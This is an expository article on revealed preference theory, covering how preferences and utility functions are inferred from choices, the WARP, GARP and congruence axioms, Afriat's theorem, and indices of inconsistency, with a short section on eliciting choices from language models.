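# Inferring the values of people and AI systems from their choices: revealed preference and its Bayesian extensions

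## What it means to infer preferences from choices

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics for inferring an agent's preferences from its choices. An agent here is anything that picks among options, such as a shopper, household, firm, animal, or computer program. Economists developed the theory to study people buying goods, and researchers have since applied the same reasoning to AI systems.

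If a host sets out tea and coffee and a guest takes tea, most people would conclude that she prefers tea. They would usually be right, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions that the choice itself does not confirm. The guest must have known that coffee was available. If the coffee pot was hidden behind the kettle, her taking tea is no evidence of whether she prefers tea to coffee. She must also have known what the options were. If she wrongly thought the coffee was instant, she was turning down instant coffee and might have accepted brewed coffee. Finally, she must have actually made a choice. If she was deep in conversation and reached for the nearest cup, she ended up with tea without choosing it over anything.

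Of these conditions, philosophers of economics have given the most attention to the one about belief. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of the subject, illustrates it with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead, does not know that she has drunk a potion that imitates death, and takes poison, although he could still have eloped with her. An observer who inferred his preference from his choice alone would conclude that he would rather die than elope with Juliet. Inferring preferences from choices therefore requires some premise about what the agent believed. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks that even an observer who knew all of an agent's beliefs could not infer the preference from the act, because a belief and a preference together do not suffice to produce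 a choice.

The inference also depends on some less obvious assumptions. The observer has to describe the options in enough detail to include whatever mattered to the chooser. For almost everyone, the preference between coffee and beer depends on the situation, such as coffee with breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon. The preference also has to last, or the host learns nothing about what to serve next time. And a single choice cannot distinguish preference from indifference, since a guest who likes both drinks equally must still take one.

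### The basic terms

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option over another, such as a guest's preference for tea over coffee. Saying only that she likes tea does not express a preference, because it makes no comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that preferences are subjective, meaning that they belong to a particular agent, so the guest's preference does not make tea the better drink. The set of options available in one choice is called the menu. If the guest chooses tea from a menu of tea and coffee, her choice is direct evidence only of how she ranks those two drinks, not of how she ranks tea against hot chocolate.

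Economists use "preference" more broadly than most people do. Suppose Bonnie would enjoy an evening out with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. In everyday English, she would prefer to go out but keeps her promise anyway. An economist would say she prefers to stay home, because in economics a preference includes everything that affects a choice except the agent's beliefs and constraints. Duty, politeness and habit all count. This makes preferences more useful for explaining behaviour, but it also means they may differ greatly from what a person enjoys or values.

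A value, as distinct from a preference, is something an agent cares about with some stability across situations, such as honesty or the welfare of one's children. It is much harder to tell whether the preferences an observer fits to an agent's choices ever amount to values than whether those choices are consistent with each other.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If the guest prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, then assigning 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water gives a utility function for her, and so does assigning 100, 2 and 1. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes a person who lists all her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row, and then numbers the rows in any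 way that increases upwards. Because the numbers only record her ranking, they don't explain why she prefers tea, and having more utility isn't her reason for choosing it.

Cardinal utility also carries information about how far apart the options are, which an observer can infer only from choices that involve risk. Suppose the observer sets the guest's utility for water at 0 and for tea at 1, then offers her either coffee for certain or a gamble that yields tea with probability *p* and water otherwise. The observer varies *p* until she is indifferent between the two. A gamble's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so this gamble has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7. The difference in utility between water and coffee is then more than twice the difference between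 coffee and tea, a comparison that has no meaning for ordinal utilities.

These numbers still have an arbitrary zero and unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Replacing every utility *u* by *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, leaves the guest's ranking of gambles unchanged, so calling one drink "twice as good" as another is meaningless. The calculation also assumes that she ranks gambles by their expected utility and believes the probabilities the host quotes. If she suspects the host of cheating, her choices reflect that suspicion as well as her taste.

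A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what an agent chooses when other options were available, while a stated preference is one that the agent reports when asked. Stated preferences can be wrong because people may misreport what they prefer or not know it. Choices cover only the options an agent actually faced, but people also have preferences about things they don't get to choose, such as which lottery ticket wins or who governs another country. One way to include these is to define preference by what the agent *would* choose if the option were available, but *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* objects that a hypothetical choice is no easier to observe than a preference. For example, an observer can only predict whether King Charles would keep the United States in NATO if it were up to him, and would base that prediction on the same evidence that bears on what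 he prefers.

The other way to learn about preferences in such cases is to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of an answer. It may be a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind, or it may be one more piece of behaviour, like reaching for a cup. On the second reading, stated and revealed preferences differ less than they seem to.

### Why Samuelson started from purchases

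The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in a 1938 article in *Economica* on the theory of demand, which explains how much of each good people buy at given prices and incomes. Economists had once based this theory on utility, which then meant a quantity of pleasure that each person tries to maximize. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure this quantity and that economists should make do with rankings. By the 1930s, most of the advanced theory relied on rankings, working with the rates at which a consumer would swap one good for another while remaining equally satisfied.

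Samuelson thought that his colleagues had not gone far enough in removing utility from economics, and he found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" even in the most modern analysis. If economists cannot know by introspection how utility behaves, he argued, many will say that they cannot know these rates of exchange that way either. He proposed to start instead from prices and purchases, which anyone can record. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost her no more has chosen the first over the second. With enough consistent observations of this kind (the next section gives the exact conditions), an economist can rank the baskets without asking what the shopper thinks or feels.

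Historians disagree about how far Samuelson meant to replace preference with choice. He is usually described as a behaviourist, someone who wants science to deal only with observable behaviour, but *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) calls this misleading because Samuelson himself advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) argues that revealed preference was always a broad programme with sharply different versions, rather than a single theory. Economists generally did not adopt the radical version, in which choice replaces preference altogether. For most practical purposes, they treat choices as evidence of preferences, a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

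### Three uses of the inference

People who infer preferences from choices want the result for different purposes, and the purposes do not all demand the same support.

The least demanding use of inferred preferences is prediction. A grocer who wants to know what his customers will buy next week can fit a utility function to what they bought this year, whether or not it describes anything in their minds. He needs their tastes to hold steady and next week's options to resemble the earlier ones. He also needs their beliefs to stay the same, or to know how they have changed. For example, shares in private prison companies rose sharply when Donald Trump won the presidency, because his opponent had proposed to shut private prisons down. Investors wanted higher returns both before and after the election, but their beliefs about which shares would provide them changed, so a forecaster who knew only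 their past trades would have missed the jump.

Judging what is good for someone from her choices requires more assumptions. Choices were used this way from the beginning. According to Econlib's biographical article *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson's goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. If she can still afford her old basket but buys a different one, she has chosen the new basket over the old. Concluding that she is better off requires two premises that the grocer did not need.

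Inferring what is good for a person from her choices assumes that she was right about what she was choosing. A forecaster can still predict a customer's choices if she keeps making the same mistakes, but Romeo's choice to die was no guide to his good, because he wrongly believed Juliet was dead. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* discusses a 2011 study in which Henderson and colleagues used how much Kenyans would pay to protect their water sources to calculate how much they would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. The result depends on what the parents believed about the causes of diarrhoea. Parents who saw no link between the water and the illness would appear to care little about their children's health, when they only lacked information.

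The other premise is that people benefit from getting what they prefer. This is often doubtful, because economists use "prefer" so broadly. Bonnie counts as having preferred to babysit, even though going out might have been better for her. Few philosophers think that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference. Those who connect well-being to preference satisfaction usually restrict which preferences count.

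To say what an agent values, an observer has to know still more about why the agent made the choice. To judge that the tea was good for the guest, the observer only needs facts about that occasion, such as that she was cold, knew what was in the pot, and felt better for drinking it. A claim about her values also has to hold on other occasions and for other kinds of choice. She may have taken tea because she likes the taste, because she avoids caffeine late in the day and thinks tea has less, or because it was already made and she did not want to trouble her host. These explanations fit the observation equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do when the host offers decaffeinated coffee or a lift home. A claim about values is more modest in one respect, since people can value things that do them no good. But the observer has to find the reason for the preference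 and show that it is the agent's own, and not a result of how somebody laid out the menu.

Inferring preferences from choices also raises the question of what sort of thing can have values. Some philosophers hold that preferences are states of mind, and others that they are patterns in behaviour. Guala holds that they are dispositions that depend on belief and can be produced by quite different inner mechanisms. This dispute matters a good deal when the agent is a machine.

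### Inference by degrees

Since any of the background assumptions may fail, it makes sense to treat choices as evidence that makes a preference more or less probable. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the data come in. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1.

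Suppose the host doesn't know whether the guest prefers tea or coffee, and gives each hypothesis a prior of 0.5. He thinks a guest who prefers tea will take it nine times in ten, and a guest who prefers coffee will still take tea two times in ten, out of politeness or inattention. (These figures are invented.) She takes tea. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that choice gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "prefers tea" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "prefers coffee", so the posterior for tea is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. If she takes tea again the next day, the same calculation raises the posterior to about 0.95.

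The assumptions about knowledge, belief and slips are now part of the likelihood. If the coffee was out of sight, the guest would have taken tea whatever she preferred, so both likelihoods are the same and the posterior stays at 0.5. Similarly, the second day's choice counts as fresh evidence only if whatever might have misled the host on the first day did not recur. If the coffee pot stood behind the kettle on both days, two cups of tea are no more evidence than one. Bayes' rule correctly computes the posterior from the likelihoods, but the host has to supply them.

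### What it means for a language model to choose

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, and a program draws the continuation from those probabilities. To have the model choose between two options, a researcher writes a passage that describes them, labels them A and B, and asks for one letter in reply. The model's "choice" is the letter it outputs.

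The researcher can draw many replies and count them, or read the probability of each label if the software gives access to it. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 on other continuations such as a refusal, then A has 0.75 of the probability assigned to the two options. A host learns less from a guest, who takes one cup and leaves no record of how close the decision was. The 0.75 is how often the model would output A rather than B in reply to that exact passage, when it gives one of the two. Inferring strength of preference from it requires a further assumption about how utilities produce probabilities.

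The conditions from the tea table apply here in altered form. The passage lists the options, so the model has received them. It is less clear whether the model treats them as real, because in many such tests the answer has no consequences and the passage may read like a quiz. Outputting the label for "save ten people", for example, doesn't save anyone. The counterpart of a slip is a tendency to output a particular label regardless of the option it stands for. A model that tended to output "A" in this way would seem to have a preference about every pair of options put to it. Researchers can check for this by swapping the labels.

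The distinction between stated and revealed preferences also applies to AI models, though it is easy to overlook. A model that answers the question "Which of these tasks would you rather do?" has stated a preference. If the prompt makes clear that the model will be given whichever task it picks, and the researcher then gives it that task, the same answer is closer to a revealed preference.

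## When a set of choices fits a single ranking

Samuelson's method yields a ranking of bundles for some sets of purchases but not others. Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. In the first week, rice costs $1 a kilogram and beans cost $2. She buys bundle A, one kilogram of rice and two of beans, for $5. Bundle B, two kilograms of rice and one of beans, would have cost $4.

Economists then say that A is directly revealed preferred to B, meaning that A, the bundle she bought, cost at least as much as B at that week's prices. In symbols, the condition is *p*₁ · *x*₁ ≥ *p*₁ · *x*₂, where *p*₁ is the list of prices in week 1, *x*₁ is bundle A and *x*₂ is bundle B. The dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results.

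B was $1 cheaper than A, so she could have bought B and spent the dollar on a little more rice and beans. If she always likes having a little more, that larger bundle was better than B, and she chose A instead. So A is *strictly* revealed preferred to B. If the two bundles had cost the same, she might have been indifferent between them and taken A by chance.

This argument needs the assumption that more is better, or at least the weaker assumption of local non-satiation, meaning that close to any bundle there is another that the agent likes more. Without it, the theory cannot rule out any set of choices. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits every possible record.

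In the second week the prices swap, so rice costs $2 and beans cost $1. She now buys B for $5, when A would have cost $4. By the same reasoning, B is strictly revealed preferred to A. No utility function on which more is better can fit both weeks, since it would have to rank A both above and below B. Perhaps her tastes changed between the weeks, or she made a mistake. She also bought more of the more expensive food each week, so she may have taken a high price as a sign of quality, in which case she cared about more than the bundles themselves.

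### Pairs, chains and ties

The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, rules out contradictory pairs like this one. It requires that if one bundle is directly revealed preferred to a second, the second is never strictly revealed preferred to the first. (Samuelson's own version was slightly stricter, because he assumed a single best bundle for every budget and so allowed no ties. Some economists call the version given here the weak *generalised* axiom.)

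Samuelson thought the weak axiom (WARP) was enough to recover a utility function, according to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003). He was right for a shopper who buys only two goods, though the proof came later. With three goods, a record can pass WARP and still fit no ranking. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three purchases, taken from Keiding and Tvede. The table shows the cost of each bundle at each set of prices.

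| Prices of the three goods | Cost of X = (4, 1, 1) | Cost of Y = (1, 4, 1) | Cost of Z = (1, 1, 4) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 5 | 22 | 13 | 25 | X |
| 5, 4, 1 | 25 | 22 | 13 | Y |
| 1, 5, 4 | 13 | 25 | 22 | Z |

When the shopper bought X, she could have bought Y for less, but she could not afford Z. When she bought Y, she could afford Z but not X, and when she bought Z, she could afford X but not Y. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together the three put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

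Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the strong axiom, which applies to chains as well as pairs. If X is directly revealed preferred to Y, and Y to Z, then X is *indirectly* revealed preferred to Z. The strong axiom forbids any chain of direct comparisons between different bundles that returns to its first bundle, so the record in the table violates it.

The strong axiom also rules out some choices that seem harmless. Suppose rice and beans each cost $1 per kilogram for two weeks. The shopper buys one kilogram of rice and three of beans in the first week, then three of rice and one of beans in the second. She spends $4 each week and could have bought the other week's bundle for the same money. Someone who likes the two bundles equally might easily do this, but it violates the strong axiom, which fits agents who have exactly one best bundle in every budget.

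Hal Varian's 1982 generalised axiom, GARP, still uses chains of comparisons but allows ties. A chain that leads back to its start violates GARP only if at least one of its comparisons is strict. The choices from the two weeks at equal prices therefore satisfy GARP, but the record in the table and the choices of the shopper who switched between A and B violate it.

People do produce records that pass WARP and fail GARP. Aguiar and colleagues describe GARP failures as routine in both field and laboratory data, and WARP failures as much rarer. A household treated as one person can produce such a record. Suppose one member ranks three options X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. If they vote on each pair, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

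Aguiar and colleagues prove that every record satisfying the pairwise axiom fits a "preference function", which assigns a number to each *pair* of bundles instead of to each bundle. A positive number means the agent prefers the first bundle to the second. Such an agent has definite preferences between two bundles but no overall ranking, so no utility function describes it. An observer who checked only for direct reversals would not notice that the ranking is missing.

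### Afriat's theorem

An agent who maximises a utility function satisfies GARP. In a chain of comparisons, each bundle has at least as high a utility as the next, and a higher one if the comparison is strict. If a chain with a strict comparison led back to its first bundle, that bundle would have a higher utility than itself.

Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967, which is much more surprising. For any finite record of prices and purchases, these conditions are equivalent:

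1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the record, so that every purchase was the best the shopper could afford.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ᵢ and positive numbers *λ*ᵢ, one of each for every observation, that solve the Afriat inequalities: *u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ *p*ᵢ · (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) for all observations *i* and *j*.
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the record.

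In the third condition, *x*ᵢ is the bundle the shopper bought in week *i*, *u*ᵢ is its utility, and *p*ᵢ is the list of that week's prices. The term *p*ᵢ · (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) is how much more bundle *j* would have cost her that week than bundle *i*, and it is negative if bundle *j* was cheaper. The multiplier *λ*ᵢ is the utility an extra dollar would have brought her that week, so it converts a difference in cost into a difference in utility.

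Bundle *j* can therefore be better than bundle *i* by at most what the extra money it cost in week *i* was worth to her. If it were better by more than that, she should have shifted money towards it. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes the inequalities as fitting the data to first-order conditions, the conditions on slopes that hold at an optimum.

The inequalities have no solution for the shopper who switched between A and B. Each week, the bundle the shopper didn't buy was $1 cheaper, so the inequalities become *u*_B ≤ *u*_A − *λ*_A and *u*_A ≤ *u*_B − *λ*_B. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −*λ*_A − *λ*_B, which is impossible when both *λ*s are positive.

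Suppose instead that rice costs $1 and beans cost $3 in the second week, when she buys B. She spends $5, and A would have cost $7. Her first choice still puts A above B, but her second no longer contradicts it, so there should be a solution.

Fostel and colleagues have a short method for finding one, which also shows why GARP guarantees that it exists. If we ignore exact ties in cost, there must be some week in which every other bundle on the record would have cost more than the one she bought. Otherwise, we could start from any week, pick a bundle that was cheaper that week than the one she bought, go to the week in which she bought that cheaper bundle, and repeat. Because the record is finite, the path would eventually return to a week it had already visited. This would form a cycle of strict comparisons, which violates GARP.

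We can set that week aside and solve the inequalities for the remaining weeks. We then restore the week and give its bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the limits set by the other weeks. Some of the other bundles may now have more utility than the restored week allows. Raising that week's *λ* fixes this, because every other bundle cost more that week than the chosen one, so a larger *λ* loosens all of the week's limits. Repeating the procedure adds one week at a time, so it works for any finite record. Ties need an extra step, because multiplying a cost difference of zero by a larger *λ* still gives zero.

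In the example, the second week is the one to set aside. Starting with A alone, we can choose *u*_A = 2 and *λ*_A = 1. Bringing B back requires *u*_B ≤ 2 + 1 × (4 − 5) = 1, so we can set *u*_B = 1. The other inequality, 2 ≤ 1 + *λ*_B × (7 − 5), holds if *λ*_B is at least ½, so we can set *λ*_B = ½.

These four numbers are enough to build a utility function for every bundle, including those she never bought. For each week, take the utility of the bundle she bought and add *λ* times the extra cost of the new bundle at that week's prices. The utility of the new bundle is the lowest of these figures. With *r* kilograms of rice and *b* of beans, the function is

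*U*(*r*, *b*) = min{2 + (*r* + 2*b* − 5), 1 + ½(*r* + 3*b* − 5)}.

It gives A a utility of 2 and B a utility of 1. Any bundle she could have afforded in the first week costs at most $5 at that week's prices, so the first figure is at most 2 and no such bundle beats A. By the same reasoning with the second figure, nothing she could have afforded in the second week beats B.

A function built this way is always concave, which means that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is never lower than the matching average of their utilities. Economists often assume concavity, and Afriat's theorem shows that no finite record of purchases could refute it without also refuting utility maximisation. A record can, however, refute smoothness alone. Dziewulski and colleagues show that if a shopper buys the same positive quantities of rice and beans at two different price ratios, any utility function that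 fits must have a kink at that bundle.

The theorem also assumes that the shopper can buy any quantity of each good, including fractions of a unit. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who buys one unit of the first good when the prices are 3 and 2, then one unit of the second when the prices are 2 and 3. She violates GARP because she chose the more expensive good both times. But if the goods come only in whole units and she just wants as many items as possible, both choices were optimal, since she could afford only one item each time. If she had another use for her change, she would buy the cheaper good each time to save money for it, and the violation would not arise.

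GARP is practical to check, even though the number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of purchases. Varian's procedure avoids listing the cycles. It records which bundles are directly revealed preferred to which, fills in the indirect comparisons, and looks for a strict comparison in the opposite direction. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of purchases. The result is only a pass or a fail, so economists also use indices that measure how inconsistent a record is.

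### Menus without prices

A diner choosing a dish and a language model choosing between options A and B have no budget and no prices to compare, so the observer has only the menus and the choices. Suppose she records every option the agent would accept from each menu, which may be more than one.

Amartya Sen studied two conditions on such records. Contraction requires that if an agent chooses an option from a menu, it still chooses that option when other options are removed. A diner who orders steak from a menu of salmon, steak and tofu should still order steak when the tofu runs out. Expansion requires that if an agent chooses an option from each of two menus, it also chooses that option from the combined menu. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) restates Sen's 1971 result that a choice function satisfies both conditions exactly when some preference relation explains it.

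That relation need not be a ranking. A guest might be unable to taste the difference between tea with no sugar and tea with half a spoonful, or between half a spoonful and a whole one, but still prefer no sugar to a whole spoonful. Offered the half and the whole, she accepts either. Offered all three, she accepts none or half but refuses the whole. Her choices satisfy contraction and expansion, but they don't fit a ranking. If the whole spoonful were as good as the half, and the half as good as none, a ranking would make the whole as good as none, and she considers it worse.

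Sen had a stronger expansion condition that excludes her. If an agent would accept either of two options from a menu, then when options are added to the menu, it must accept both or neither. Together with contraction, this condition is equivalent to WARP for menus, as *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (2017) sets out. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that if the observer has the agent's choices from every finite menu, WARP holds exactly when a complete and transitive ranking explains those choices. A complete ranking compares every two options. Schenone (2023) calls this equivalence a foundational result of economic theory.

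WARP is enough here, though it was too weak for the three bundles in the table, because the observer now has choices from *every* menu. Suppose a diner takes soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup. No two of these choices conflict, so on their own they satisfy WARP despite forming a cycle. But one of the menus contains all three dishes, and whatever she takes from it will contradict one of her earlier choices. If she takes soup, for instance, contraction requires her to take soup over pasta, and she did the opposite.

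Few experiments offer every menu, since even ten options make more than a thousand of them. For incomplete data, the right condition is Marcel Richter's congruence axiom of 1966, which works like GARP without prices. Here *x* R *y* means that the agent chose *x* from some menu that included *y*, and *x* P *y* means that it also did not choose *y* from that menu. Congruence requires that if a chain of R comparisons leads from *x* to *y*, then *y* P *x* does not hold. Richter proved that choices satisfy congruence exactly when there is a complete and transitive ranking whose best options on each menu are the ones the agent chose. The result holds for any set of menus and any kind of option, including groceries, jobs and answers to a moral question.

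With budgets, the price difference showed that the shopper strictly preferred her purchase, but with menus the observer has to assume that the options the agent did not choose were worse. That assumption can fail if the instructions allow only one answer, because the agent may have had to pick between equally good options. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, distinguish strong rationalisation, which requires the chosen options to be exactly the best ones, from weak rationalisation, which only requires them to be among the best. Under weak rationalisation, an agent that is indifferent between all options again fits any data, unless the observer adds an assumption about which options are better.

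### What a consistent record leaves open

A record of choices that passes the test is still consistent with many utility functions. The utility numbers only rank the options, so any increasing transformation of a function that fits will also fit, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes.

The members of the family can also rank options differently. In the rice and beans example, *λ*_B had to be at least ½, and the choice of ½ was arbitrary. With *λ*_B = 2, the utilities of A and B are still 2 and 1, and the new function fits her purchases in both weeks just as well. But the two functions rank six kilograms of rice and no beans, which she could not afford in either week, differently. The first gives this bundle a utility of 1.5, which is worse than A, and the second gives it 3, which is better.

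All the functions that fit agree on how to rank the bundles she bought, insofar as the record compares them. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the exact condition for locally non-satiated functions: all of them rank one purchased bundle at least as high as another if and only if the first is revealed preferred to the second, directly or through a chain. If, in each week, the shopper could not have afforded any bundle she bought in another week, the functions need not agree at all, because for any ordering of her purchases there is a well-behaved utility function that fits her choices and produces that ordering. Fostel and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the function that Afriat's method constructs.

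*Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) treats as separate questions whether the choices contain direct reversals, whether a single ordering fits them all, and whether there is enough data to identify that ordering. The last question is easy to overlook when a program returns a complete utility function, because the output doesn't show which comparisons came from the choices and which from the method.

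### When more choices settle the preference

Chambers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the family shrinks as the choices accumulate. In their setup, an experimenter offers a subject a series of pairs of bets, each with a money payment that depends on an uncertain event. The tested bets must include one arbitrarily close to any possible bet, and the experimenter must eventually ask about every pair of tested bets. The subject's preference must be continuous, so that tiny changes in the bets do not flip a strict preference, and monotone, so that a bet that pays more whatever happens is at least as good. If each new estimate also has these properties and strongly rationalises the choices so far, the estimates converge on the subject's true preference.

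Monotonicity lets the experimenter use choices between tested bets to infer preferences between untested ones. Suppose the subject prefers a bet that pays $50 if it rains and $20 if it doesn't to a sure $30, but the experimenter tests neither option. She may still have seen him choose a bet that pays $49 if it rains and $19 if it doesn't over a sure $31. Any monotone preference that fits this choice must also rank the first bet above the sure $30, because the first bet pays more than the one he took whether or not it rains, and $30 is less than the $31 he refused. As the tested bets get closer together, they determine more of the remaining comparisons in this way. The argument works because everybody agrees on what counts as having more money. For options such as careers or moral principles, an observer may not be able to assume in advance which changes are improvements.

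Recovering a *utility function* takes more care than recovering a preference. If a function represents the subject's preference correctly, so does that function divided by 2, by 3, by 4, and so on. But these functions flatten out towards one that is zero everywhere, which represents total indifference. Chambers and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that it isn't enough for a utility function to be unique up to its zero and unit, which decision theorists usually try to prove. For bets, they fix the utility of the lowest payment at 0 and of the highest at 1. Then, for a broad class of theories of choice under uncertainty, the utilities converge whenever the preferences do.

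The subject may also make mistakes, as long as his chance of picking the better option exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The experimenter then picks the utility function that agrees with as many of his choices as possible. Under further restrictions on the preferences, this estimate also converges, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. If the options are bundles of two goods, and scaling both bundles by the same factor never changes which one the subject prefers, then halving the guaranteed margin of error takes 256 times as many choices.

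The theorem assumes that the subject has a true preference for the estimates to converge on. The estimates themselves can give an experimenter some evidence about whether this is so. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who suspects that Bob discounts the future exponentially, meaning that each further day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same percentage. If her estimates do not settle on a preference of that form, she may conclude that her hypothesis was wrong.

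### Tests that nobody could fail

Passing GARP is only informative if the agent could have failed. Suppose prices never change and the shopper's budget rises from $5 one week to $10 the next. If she spends all her money each week, she could have bought her first bundle again in the second week, but she could not have afforded her second bundle in the first. Her choices can only reveal a preference for the second bundle over the first, so she passes whatever she buys. The same is true whenever one budget lies entirely inside the other. She can contradict herself only if the budgets cross, so that each allows something the other does not.

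Even when a shopper's budgets allow her to violate GARP, she may not do so. In the original example, with prices of $1 and $2 that swap in the second week, suppose she spends $5 each week by picking a random point on her budget line. A third of each line lies within the other week's budget, and she violates GARP only if both picks land in those parts. That happens one time in nine, so a shopper with no preferences would pass eight times in nine.

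More purchases help, but it is hard to know how many are enough. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a consumer whose purchases on ten grocery trips pass the test to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They assume that the observer samples prices at random and that purchases change only gradually as prices change. With enough observations, any pattern of demand that fits the data must then be close to the consumer's real one, so a consumer who is far from rational will probably fail the test. They calculate how many purchases are enough to detect a departure of a given size from rationality with a given probability. The calculation requires a limit on how sharply the consumer responds to prices, which they admit may be difficult to determine in practice.

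The other way to make the test empty is to describe the options too finely. The shopper who switched between A and B contradicted herself only if A in the first week and A in the second count as the same option, and likewise for B. If they are different options, she consistently preferred first-week A to first-week B and second-week B to second-week A. The diner who refuses steak when the tofu runs out can be defended in the same way, if "steak with tofu on the menu" counts as a separate dish. When every option appears on only one menu, no chain of comparisons can lead back to its start, so any behaviour fits some ranking. But such a ranking can't be used to predict choices from the next menu, because all the options on it will be new. To get a test that someone could fail, the observer has to decide which differences between options matter, because GARP doesn't specify them.

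## Measuring how inconsistent choices are

Most people fail GARP if they make enough choices. In a 2014 experiment by Ahn and colleagues, 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at different prices each time. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) found in *GARP-EFM* that only 20 of them passed. One slip of the mouse can produce a violation in a record that otherwise fits a utility function perfectly, so the other 134 did not necessarily choose at random. The test also becomes harder to pass as people make more choices, because each new choice can contradict any earlier one. Economists therefore use measures that distinguish a small lapse from choices that follow no ranking at all.

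### Three measures of inconsistency

The most common measure, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI. The shopper who bought bundle A one week and bundle B the next spent $5 each time, when the other bundle would have cost $4. Under GARP, any saving she passed up, however small, shows that she strictly preferred what she bought. The efficiency index relaxes this by ignoring small savings. At efficiency level *e*, a purchase is revealed preferred to another bundle only if the other bundle cost at most *e* times what she spent:

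*e* × *p*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ.

The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the record satisfies GARP. At *e* = 0.9, the shopper's $5 counts as $4.50. The other bundle cost $4 in each week, which is still less, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8, her $5 counts as $4. Both comparisons become ties, which GARP allows, so her index is 0.8.

She chose as if she had thrown away 20% of her budget each week and spent the rest consistently. Afriat proved in 1973 that this interpretation is exact. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) restates the result, a utility function fits a record at efficiency *e* if and only if the record satisfies GARP at that level. Fitting at efficiency *e* means that the function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything that cost no more than *e* times the amount spent.

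Houtman and Maks proposed a simpler measure in 1985, the largest number of choices an observer can keep without any violation among them. For this shopper it is one out of two, since dropping either week removes the contradiction. The count needs no prices, so it also works for choices from menus. But a one-cent violation counts the same as a $100 one. The count is also hard to compute for long records. Seror (2025) notes in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly.

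Echenique, Lee and Shum's money pump index, from 2011, measures how much a trader could earn from someone's inconsistency. Suppose the prices of rice and beans swap every week. Each week, a trader who knows a shopper's habits can buy the bundle she will want next week for $4 and sell her the bundle she wants this week for its market price of $5. Over two weeks he spends $8 and takes in $10, so his profit is $2 of the $10 she spent, and the index is 0.2. A higher index means less consistent choices, unlike the efficiency index, which is 1 for a consistent shopper.

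These measures can rank the same records differently from most to least inconsistent. In each record in the table, the shopper buys A for $5 in the first week, when B costs $4, and buys B in the second week. Only the second week's prices differ between records.

| Second-week prices of rice and beans | Cost of B (bought) | Cost of A | Efficiency index | Largest consistent subset | Money pump index |
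|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 and $1.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0.2 |
| $1.70 and $1.60 | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.98 | 1 of 2 | 0.11 |
| $2.00 and $2.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.09 |

In the middle row, the efficiency index is close to 1 because removing any one comparison from a cycle breaks it. Once *e* falls below 0.98, the ten-cent saving in the second week no longer counts, and the record is consistent with a shopper who prefers A and made a small mistake. The money pump index still includes the full dollar from the first week.

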